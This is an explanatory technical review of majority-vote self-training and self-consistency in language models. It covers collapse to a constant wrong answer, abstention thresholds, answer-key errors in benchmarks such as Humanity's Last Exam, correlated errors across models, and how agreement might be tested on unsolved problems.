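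Low accuracy does not always prevent improvement. Wang and colleagues, whose analysis separates wrong majorities from unlucky draws, applied the original method to five models on AIME 2025. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 6.1% to 17.4%, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct from 8.0% to 15.2%. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started at 2.4% and ended at 3.3%, or one problem out of 30. Training collapsed for the two weakest models, which had started at 0.3% and 0.8%.

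All five models were given the same problems, so the result depended on the model as well as on the test. A model that averages 6% can still improve by training on its majority answers, because wrong answers to AIME problems tend to scatter, and the right answer can then be the most common one even if it is rare. A model that almost never produces the right answer seldom has a correct majority answer to train on.

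### Labels for questions that a model writes itself

Fixed test sets allow comparisons between easy and hard questions, but they don't show what happens as one model moves on to harder material. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained two copies of a model together. The Challenger writes mathematics questions and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Challenger's reward, apart from a penalty for repetition, is

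1 − 2|C − 1/2|,

which is highest when half of the Solver's answers match the plurality answer and zero when all of them do. The Solver then trains on its own majority labels, using only questions on which between three and seven of the ten answers matched the label.

Huang and colleagues checked the labels from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini. The last column gives the accuracy of one fixed Solver, taken from the end of the first round and judged by GPT-4o.

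| Training round | Labels right, judged by GPT-4o | Labels right, judged by Gemini | Fixed Solver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 59% |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 53% |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 47% |
| 4 | not tested | 42.2% | not tested |

The fixed Solver's falling accuracy suggests that the questions became harder, although the untrained model did slightly better on the second set (52.5%) than on the first (48%). The majority vote remained more accurate than a single answer throughout. In the third round, 63% of the labels were right by GPT-4o's judgement, compared with 44% to 50.5% of answers from the four versions of the model tested.

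The GPT-4o figures cover only questions that passed the filter, so every vote share was between 0.3 and 0.7 in all three rounds. Label accuracy still fell by 16 points. Unlike the comparisons between whole tests, this one holds agreement roughly constant, so the decline suggests that the same moderate vote share became a weaker sign of correctness as the questions changed. Vote shares could have shifted between 0.3 and 0.7, but only a large shift would explain the whole decline.

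Part of the decline may come from flawed questions. A question with missing information or two defensible readings also splits the Solver's answers, so the Challenger gets a high reward for writing it. The judges' figures are also uncertain, because the questions have no answer key and the two judges differ by 8 to 14 points. If a judge makes more mistakes on harder questions, it will reject more correct labels, and it will also accept some wrong ones when it makes the same mistake as the Solver.

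In each round, Gemini's results for label accuracy differed by less than 4 points between Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, even though the largest model was far better at mathematics. Each Challenger had adapted its questions to its own Solver, so models of different strength had similarly divided votes and similarly unreliable labels.

Less accurate labels did not immediately make the models worse. The 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 49.1% over three rounds, although Gemini judged fewer than half of the third round's labels correct, and then fell to 46.5% in the fourth. The smallest model's score began to fall after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues conclude that label errors are not the only cause of the eventual decline, and suggest that training on self-generated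 data also makes a model's outputs less varied.

### Two runs in which agreement replaced accuracy

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct collapsed when trained on its majority answers to AIME 2025, where it had almost no correct answers to reinforce. Before training, 0.8% of its answers were correct, or roughly eight in 960 if it answers each of the 30 problems 32 times. The accuracy of its majority labels stayed close to zero throughout training. The majority answer's average vote share rose steadily toward one, while the model's accuracy fell to zero.

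The model had little accuracy to lose, so the drop in accuracy is not very informative. The rise in vote share matters more. At the end of the run, someone without the answer key would have seen near-unanimous answers to some of the hardest problems in the experiment, and almost all of those answers were wrong. The training had produced that agreement, so it was no longer evidence of how the model would have answered independently of the vote.

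Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 problems from the MATH training set, of which it initially answered 44.0% correctly. By the last 50 training steps, it was answering "1" to nearly every problem. The average reward had risen from 1.354 to 1.996 out of 2 (one point for matching the majority answer and one for correct formatting), while accuracy had fallen to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1.

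A wrong majority on each separate problem cannot explain this result, because a model that starts at 44% must have had many right majorities. Ye and colleagues propose a feedback loop that connects the problems:

1. One answer happens to win more votes than others across a batch of problems.
2. Training makes the model more likely to write that answer. The same parameters produce the answers to all problems, so its probability also rises on problems where it was rare.
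3. The answer wins more votes in the next batch, and training reinforces it again.
4. When nearly every sample gives that answer, the few that differ receive large penalties, which keeps the model from recovering.

They prove that such a state is stable in a simplified model of the training. The proof does not imply that every run will reach it, but two other results support the explanation. The same language model remained stable when Ye and colleagues trained it on the same problems with the real answer key. In the runs on majority labels, the probabilities of the final answer's tokens moved much further from their original values than the probabilities of the reasoning tokens before it.

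In one of their examples, the model's final answer contradicts its correct reasoning. The problem asks for the sum of the positions of a curve's two vertical asymptotes. The model correctly finds −2/3 and −1 and adds them to get −5/3, but then writes that the answer is 1. A vote over final answers would count this sample as support for 1.

The model could solve a good share of the problems when training began, so difficulty was not the main cause of this collapse. Greater ability seems to reduce the collapse without preventing it. Qwen3-14B-Base started at 76.3% on a set of 5,000 MATH problems, peaked at 79.8% and ended at 75.1%.

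### Abstaining when agreement is weak

Yeom and colleagues found that answers to hard problems often scatter. A system can therefore avoid some wrong labels by leaving questions unlabeled when agreement is weak.

EasyRL, the training method that Yu and colleagues propose, abstains in this way. It first trains a model on 2,000 problems with known answers, rated 3.0 to 4.5 on the ten-point AoPS scale. The model then answers 18,000 harder problems, rated 5.0 to 10.0, twice each. If the two answers match, they become the label. If they differ, the model reconsiders them, and the method accepts the new answer only if the entropy of the proposed answers is at most 0.3. Two different answers alone have an entropy of 0.69, so the stated rule would reject them. The remaining problems carry over to the next of three rounds.

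Label accuracy fell steeply with difficulty for a comparison model that had not gone through these rounds. Accuracy was steadier for the model that had gone through them, and it improved even on problems rated 9.0 to 10.0. But Yu and colleagues measured accuracy after discarding the uncertain labels, so part of the steadiness may come from which problems remained at each level. The known answers also stayed in the training data throughout, which gave the model a correction it would not get from majority labels alone.

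The collision rate determines how much protection a two-sample rule offers. If single-sample accuracy on a question is p and the collision rate is c, two samples agree on the right answer with probability p² and on a wrong one with probability (1 − p)²c. An accepted label is therefore right with probability

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²c).

The following table uses two collision rates that Althoubi measured for Qwen3-8B without reasoning: 0.14 on the AIME and 0.65 on GPQA Diamond.

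| Single-sample accuracy | Collision rate | Chance that two samples agree | Label right if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.14 | 50% | 97% |
| 70% | 0.65 | 55% | 89% |
| 30% | 0.14 | 16% | 57% |
| 30% | 0.65 | 41% | 22% |

On a hard question with scattered errors, the rule usually abstains, and the labels it does accept are right more often than not. When errors coincide, it accepts a label 41% of the time, and that label is less likely to be right than a single sample. Requiring more samples to agree would help when errors are scattered, but not when they coincide and one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

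Abstention also filters out labels that depend on chance in sampling, because an answer with only a narrow lead has a low vote share. But it also discards some correct labels, including those where the right answer leads with only 30% of the samples.

An agreement threshold cannot filter out a wrong answer that most samples share. It also becomes less useful during training, because training raises agreement. At the start of the AIME 2025 run, a threshold might have excluded many problems, but by the end nearly every label would have passed. In the run that converged on "1", the most damaging labels eventually had the strongest agreement.

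Wang and colleagues tested a softer form of abstention, which limits how much the model can learn from questions with weak majorities. It matched or beat the best of three existing methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. On AIME 2025, it still collapsed for the same two models as the original method did. Those models' answers had almost never been right to begin with.

Catching a strong but wrong majority requires evidence from outside the vote. Liao and colleagues had a second model write a short program to check each sample, and gave extra votes to samples whose answers the program reproduced. After training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8% accuracy with this check, compared with 15.8% without it. But the check changed the majority label on only 5.4% of AIME problems, compared with 12.9% on MATH-500, so most of the wrong majorities on the harder test remained.

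## Problems whose answers no one can check

Researchers knew that the near-unanimous answers in the AIME 2025 training run were wrong because they had an answer key. Agreement would be most useful on open research problems, which have no key. A user who has found that 90% of the exam answers on which a model's samples strongly agree are right may want to trust a similar level of agreement on an unsolved problem just as much. People outside the field can rarely check the answer, since skilled non-experts scored only 34% even on GPQA. The user therefore has to extrapolate from questions with known answers.

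### What votes alone can establish

If a problem has one correct answer, low agreement means that most samples are wrong, even when no one can check them. The correct answer can't have more votes than the plurality answer, so the share of correct samples is at most the plurality answer's vote share. If that share is 0.2, at least 80% of the samples are wrong. High agreement doesn't show that the plurality answer is right, even at a vote share of 0.9.

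Counting votes over many problems doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a model answers 1,000 unsolved problems and its samples agree strongly on 300. Either of these situations would produce that count.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a right plurality answer | 500 | 100 |
| Strong agreement when right (a) | 50% | 30% |
| Strong agreement when wrong (b) | 10% | 30% |
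| Strongly agreed answers that are right | 250 | 30 |
| Strongly agreed answers that are wrong | 50 | 270 |
| Right, given strong agreement | 83% | 10% |

More samples would show which answer each vote converges on, but not which of the two situations holds. For this reason, Wang and colleagues treat a high vote share only as a sign that a new set of samples would produce the same answer. Telling the situations apart requires outside information about a, b or the base rate, which usually comes from a set of easier questions.

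### Carrying a calibration curve to harder problems

A calibration curve, measured on questions with an answer key, gives the fraction of plurality answers that are right at each vote share. Anyone who applies it to harder problems assumes that these fractions stay the same. By Bayes' rule, they stay the same only if the base rate and the discrimination are both unchanged, or if changes in the two cancel.

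A more modest method lets the base rate change and assumes only that a and b carry over. If a fraction s of the hard problems reach strong agreement, then s = (1 − w)a + wb, so the share of wrong-majority questions is

w = (a − s)/(a − b).

This method fails on the invented difficulty groups used earlier to illustrate Bayes' rule. In the easy group, a was 0.8 and b was 0.3. In the hard group where a and b were both 0.3, 30% of questions reached strong agreement. With the easy group's values, the formula gives w = 1, meaning that every plurality answer is wrong, but 40% are right. In the other hard group, only 18% reached strong agreement, and the formula gives w = 1.24. That value is impossible, so it at least shows that a or b has changed.

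Few experiments fit a curve on easy questions and evaluate it on hard ones, but some published results allow a similar comparison. In Huang and colleagues' self-training experiment, a curve fitted to the first round's majority labels would have overestimated accuracy by 16 points two rounds later, as judged by GPT-4o.

When all four models in Liu's panel gave the same answer to a MATH-500 problem, it was right 99.5% of the time. That accuracy held on the AIME, where every unanimous answer was right, but fell to 77% on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro. The results on the last three tests are uncertain. Liu's scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are suspiciously low, and the AIME result covers at most about 24 problems, because two of the models disagreed on at least 60% of the AIME problems. Even if unanimous answers were wrong 12% of the time, 24 of them would all be right about one time in twenty.

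Liu also derived a formula that predicts the accuracy of the panel's vote from the models' average accuracy, the correlation between their errors and the distribution of their wrong answers. It overestimated accuracy on all seven tests, by less than half a percentage point on GSM8K and MATH-500, 2.5 points on OlympiadBench, 5.6 on AIME 2024 and 9.8 on AIME 2025. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the last two gaps amount to only two or three problems, but overestimates are the errors that matter when extrapolating to harder questions.

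Liu also took the pattern of wrong answers from the other six tests instead of the one being predicted, and the average error was still small, at 2.4 points. The pattern may therefore carry over fairly well between tests. But the other two inputs presumably still came from the predicted test's answer key, and unsolved problems don't have one.

Researchers could instead measure a and b at several levels of difficulty and extend the trend to problems no one can check. The measurements at the hardest levels matter most, and they depend on the answer keys of the hardest tests.

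### Errors in the answer keys

Those answer keys contain many errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Domain experts checked the question, the listed answer and the reference solution separately, and two independent teams proposed repairs for the flawed items. The reviewers accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

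Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the reference solution, which does not affect scores. The others changed the question or the answer. These corrections raised the published accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 38 points on the affected questions and by 10 points on the whole text-only test, which implies that they affected about 26% of the test's questions. Most other models' results imply nearly the same share. Zhai and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate by Andrew White of FutureHouse that about 30% of the test's chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong.

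One of the corrected questions is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The question is what fraction of tokens the second model accepts if the two models are identical. The original answer key gave "less than 1" because different hardware routines round numbers differently, but in theory the fraction is exactly 1. Under the original key, a model that answered 1 in all 20 samples would have been counted as unanimous but wrong.

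Errors in the answer key can make agreement look less informative than it is. Suppose a model takes a hard test with 1,000 questions. Its plurality answer is actually right on 500 questions, and its samples agree strongly on 300 of those. The plurality answer is wrong on the other 500, with strong agreement on 100. The next table shows what an audit would measure if key errors were equally common on all these questions and no plurality answer matched a wrong key.

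| Wrong answers in the key | Right, given strong agreement | Measured a | Measured b | Factor (a/b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 71% | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2.7 |
| 25% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 2.1 |

If answer keys are nearly perfect on easy tests but contain more errors on harder ones, those errors alone could make agreement seem worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the harder tests. The review of Humanity's Last Exam found a similar effect on stated confidence. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on questions whose wording or answer was corrected. Nobody has published the same comparison for vote shares on this test.

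The corrected key may still favor the models. The reviewers looked at eight attempts per question from several models and could re-examine a question when these conflicted with the key. Models also suggested some of the repairs. Zhai and colleagues did not accept agreement between models as proof, and experts made the final decisions. But a key error that models contradict is easier to notice than one they share, so the remaining errors are more likely to be mistakes that both the models and the question's author made. Because of those errors, wrong answers are marked right and agreement looks more reliable than it is.

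Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of about 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 (43%) and, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), 19 of about 50 in Tier 4, the hardest part (38%). The flawed share therefore did not rise with difficulty in FrontierMath, although reviewers are more likely to overlook errors in the hardest problems. Ding does not estimate how many GPQA questions have a wrong answer key.

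Agreement between models has exposed some wrong answers in answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which compared models on statistics exams, rechecked every multiple-choice question for which at most one model's answer matched the key. It found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school contest with 25 multiple-choice questions, and none in the keys to two other exams. One of the two listed three sampling methods in the wrong order.

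A larger check suggests that such cases are the minority. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, flagged a question whenever at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key listed a different one. GPT-5.4 then compared the key with authoritative sources, and people reviewed its findings. The key was wrong in 23.8% of the flagged questions that were checked. So when most models agree on an answer that differs from the key, there is a real chance that the key is wrong, but the models are more likely to be wrong.

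### Agreement between different models

Adding samples from other models can change which answer leads, even when more samples from the same model can't. Suppose three models each give the correct answer to a problem in 30% of samples, one particular wrong answer in 60%, and scattered answers in the rest. A vote over any one model's samples converges on its most common wrong answer. If that answer is different for each model, the pooled samples contain the correct answer 30% of the time and each of the three wrong answers 20% of the time, so the pooled vote is right even though each model's own vote is wrong. If all three models share the same most common wrong answer, it gets 60% of the pooled votes and wins.

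Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, express this as a margin. If p is the models' average accuracy and κ is the fraction of their wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer, the correct answer's expected lead is

Δ = p − κ(1 − p).

In the example, Δ is +0.10 when the favorites differ and −0.30 when they match. Drawing more samples from the same models changes neither p nor κ. A panel is therefore useful to the extent that its members make different mistakes, and several studies have measured how often they do.

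*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On about 14,000 four-option questions answered by 71 models, the average across pairs was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. On about 12,000 questions, most with ten options, answered by 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

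Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models. On the four-option questions, raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added about 14 percentage points to the match rate, while sharing a developer added 2. Capable models from different companies may therefore offer less protection against shared mistakes than their separate origins suggest. Errors in the answer key could account for some of the effect of accuracy, because two strong models that both find the true answer to a mislabelled question are counted as making the same mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of apparent errors as accuracy rises.

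Tan and colleagues' overlap figure of 9.6% does not contradict these results, because it measures something different. Suppose one model gives the same wrong answer in every sample on each of 100 questions. A second model is right on 55 and wrong on 45. On 27 of those 45, it usually gives the first model's answer, and on 10 of those 27 it does so in every sample. By a measure like Kim and colleagues', the models match on 27 of the 45 questions both get wrong, or 60%, while by Tan and colleagues' measure they share 10 of 100 repeated errors, or 10%. Tan and colleagues' questions were also free-form, which allows wrong answers to differ more.

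The low figure means that when one model repeats an error, a second model will often give a different answer, which provides a warning. The high figure means that when the second model is also wrong, it will often give the same wrong answer. Ding also found this when comparing GPT-4.1 with Claude models. The high figure is more relevant to unsolved problems, where both models may usually be wrong.

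Models that all miss a question do not always choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models in the study had missed. The share of models choosing the most common wrong answer ranged from 23%, about what random choice would produce, to 100%, with questions spread roughly evenly across that range. The models are old, and selecting questions that every model missed also selects questions with incorrect answer keys, which would account for some of the unanimous cases.

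Panels of different models do better than repeated samples of one model on some tests. Liu measured an average correlation between errors of 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for models from one family and 0.47 for models from different developers. On AIME 2024, panels were 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more accurate than one model sampled equally often, with the accuracy of the individual members matched. The difference is only four or five problems out of 30, but this comparison is better evidence than most, which don't control for some models being stronger.

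In Shen and Yao's experiment, three other models answered a question whenever Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B had changed its answer during its reasoning. This raised accuracy in 12 of 14 combinations of model and test, but the three included the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, whose greater ability may explain part of the gain. Asking the original model to choose between its two answers did not work as well. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B chose its later answer 95% of the time and chose the earlier one in only 7% of the cases where only the earlier one was right.

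A panel can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On problems with no answer key, though, nobody can be sure which model is best to rely on instead of the vote. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, although with 15 models some of those right answers will be lucky guesses. Among the models that missed a question, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option. This average may overstate the overlap, because a question that only one model missed would count as complete agreement.

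### An experiment on voting without verification

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) reach the broadest negative conclusion about voting. Their paper, *Consensus is Not Verification*, has also appeared at the ICML machine learning conference as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. They tested five open-weight models, from 4 to 235 billion parameters, on questions with two possible answers, and drew 25 samples per question at each of two temperatures. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, BoolQ (factual questions), Com2Sense (whether a described situation makes sense) and a new set about events after the models' training data ended. The table gives the range across models at the higher temperature.

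| Test | Questions | Single sample right | Vote of 25 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, yes/no only | 35 | 10% to 28% | 9% to 29% |
| BoolQ | 100 | 61% to 80% | 61% to 80% |
| Com2Sense | 100 | 52% to 76% | 28% to 77% |
| Future events | 100 | 49% to 53% | 45% to 54% |

Voting produced no consistent gain, and neither did weighting votes by stated confidence or by a model's prediction of how popular an answer would be. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that agreement cannot replace an external check. Two-option questions are in one respect the least favorable setting for voting, because all wrong votes go to the same answer, although the researchers describe this setting as the most favorable. The results therefore provide little evidence about problems with many possible answers.

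Two of the results also have simpler explanations. Accuracy on Com2Sense fell by 23 to 24 points for three of the four models tested. Such similar drops in models of different ability suggest a fault in the scoring, which excluded unreadable answers and counted ties as "false". On Humanity's Last Exam, pooling all five models' votes gave only 5.7% accuracy, or two questions out of 35. But the exam included only questions that leading models of the time had failed. When there are only two options, a question that misled those models is likely to mislead similar ones, and an error in the answer key would cause correct answers to be marked wrong for both groups.

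The same selection explains why reversing the "surprisingly popular" rule gave 80% accuracy on the exam questions. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted, in the hope that a knowledgeable minority expects to be outvoted. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues infer from the reversed rule's accuracy that surprisingly popular answers tended to be wrong, but reversing the vote itself would give 94% on a set of yes/no questions where the vote is right 5.7% of the time.

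Their mathematics results are more informative about difficulty. They drew 200 samples for each of 128 MATH problems and 128 AIME problems and looked at the problems where the most common answer was wrong. On these problems, the most common wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of the wrong samples on MATH, depending on the model, but only 20% to 63% on the harder AIME. Althoubi found the same contrast, and the same selection problem applies here, because some models had as few as five such problems on MATH.

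In Wang, Wei and colleagues' original experiment, voting raised PaLM's accuracy on grade-school math problems by 18 points without a verifier. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that voting succeeds in mathematics because a verifier can remove wrong answers, but this gain is better explained by wrong answers scattering and so splitting their votes.

The experiment also included a control with no correct answers. The researchers generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked models to respond to each with A, B, C or D. They measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models match only as often as their general letter preferences predict and 1 if they always match. Several pairs scored well above 0, and the highest reached 0.35. If each model used the four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean that the two models chose the same letter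 for 51% of the strings, compared with 25% by chance.

The models must have responded to the strings in similar ways, perhaps by picking an option letter that happened to appear in the string, because kappa already corrects for a shared preference for one letter. Different models can therefore agree even when a question has no correct answer. The control does not show how much of their agreement on real problems has the same cause, since a difficult problem contains much more that a model can use than a random string does.

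### Recording answers before the truth is known

The future-events questions are the closest to a direct test of vote share on problems no one can check, because the models could not have learned the answers. The models' accuracy was about 50%, as expected from guessing, yet the plurality answer changed between the two temperatures in only 3.8% of cases. A model can therefore give the same answer repeatedly without any information about the outcome. These questions test knowledge of events rather than reasoning, so they may not represent unsolved problems that a model could work out.

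Researchers could run a similar test on unsolved problems by drawing many samples now, storing the full vote counts and waiting for solutions. Those solutions must come from people who did not rely on the model's answer. The problems solved first will tend to be the easier ones, so even if agreement predicts accuracy on them, it may not do so on the rest.

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a suitable collection of problems, drawn from about 3 million unanswered questions on the Stack Exchange websites. Rules based on age, views and votes reduced these to 33,916. Language models screened the remainder for clarity and difficulty, leaving 7,685, and human reviewers selected 500. The researchers monitor whether anyone solves these questions and publish the models' attempts on a website where experts can review them.

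Nie and colleagues tested whether models can judge a proposed answer rather than how often samples agree, but the same problem of extrapolation arises. They developed their methods on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, about 13% of which were correct. When five models all judged an answer correct, it was right 25% of the time. The best method combined repeated checks by two models. Of the answers it approved, 40% were correct, but it approved only a quarter of all the correct answers. Models also tended to overrate answers from their own developer's models.

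A single model ran a series of checks on answers to the unsolved questions. With OpenAI's o3, this method had been right about 31% of the time on the exam questions. It approved 144 answers to the unsolved questions. People could check 91 of them, and only 10 (11%) were correct. Many of the others cited nonexistent references, which the checks had missed.

The fall from 31% to 11% could mean that the checks became worse at recognising right answers, or just that fewer of the proposed answers were right. On the exam questions, approval multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 3. If it did the same on the unsolved questions, about 4% of all the proposed answers would have to be right to produce the 11%, which is plausible for such difficult questions. Separating the two explanations would require checking some of the rejected answers too. The models date from 2025 and current ones would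 solve more of the questions, but a test of vote shares would still need to check some answers with low agreement.

Researchers could avoid waiting for solutions by testing older models on problems that have since been solved. An open-weight model released before a problem was solved was trained without the solution and is still available to sample. However, its training data may have included many papers that stated the expected answer, so strong agreement among its samples might reflect those papers rather than progress on the problem. For a fair test, researchers would have to include every problem on an existing list that has since been solved, even those where the expected answer was right. Otherwise, they would mostly pick famous surprises, which would make agreement look less reliable than it is.
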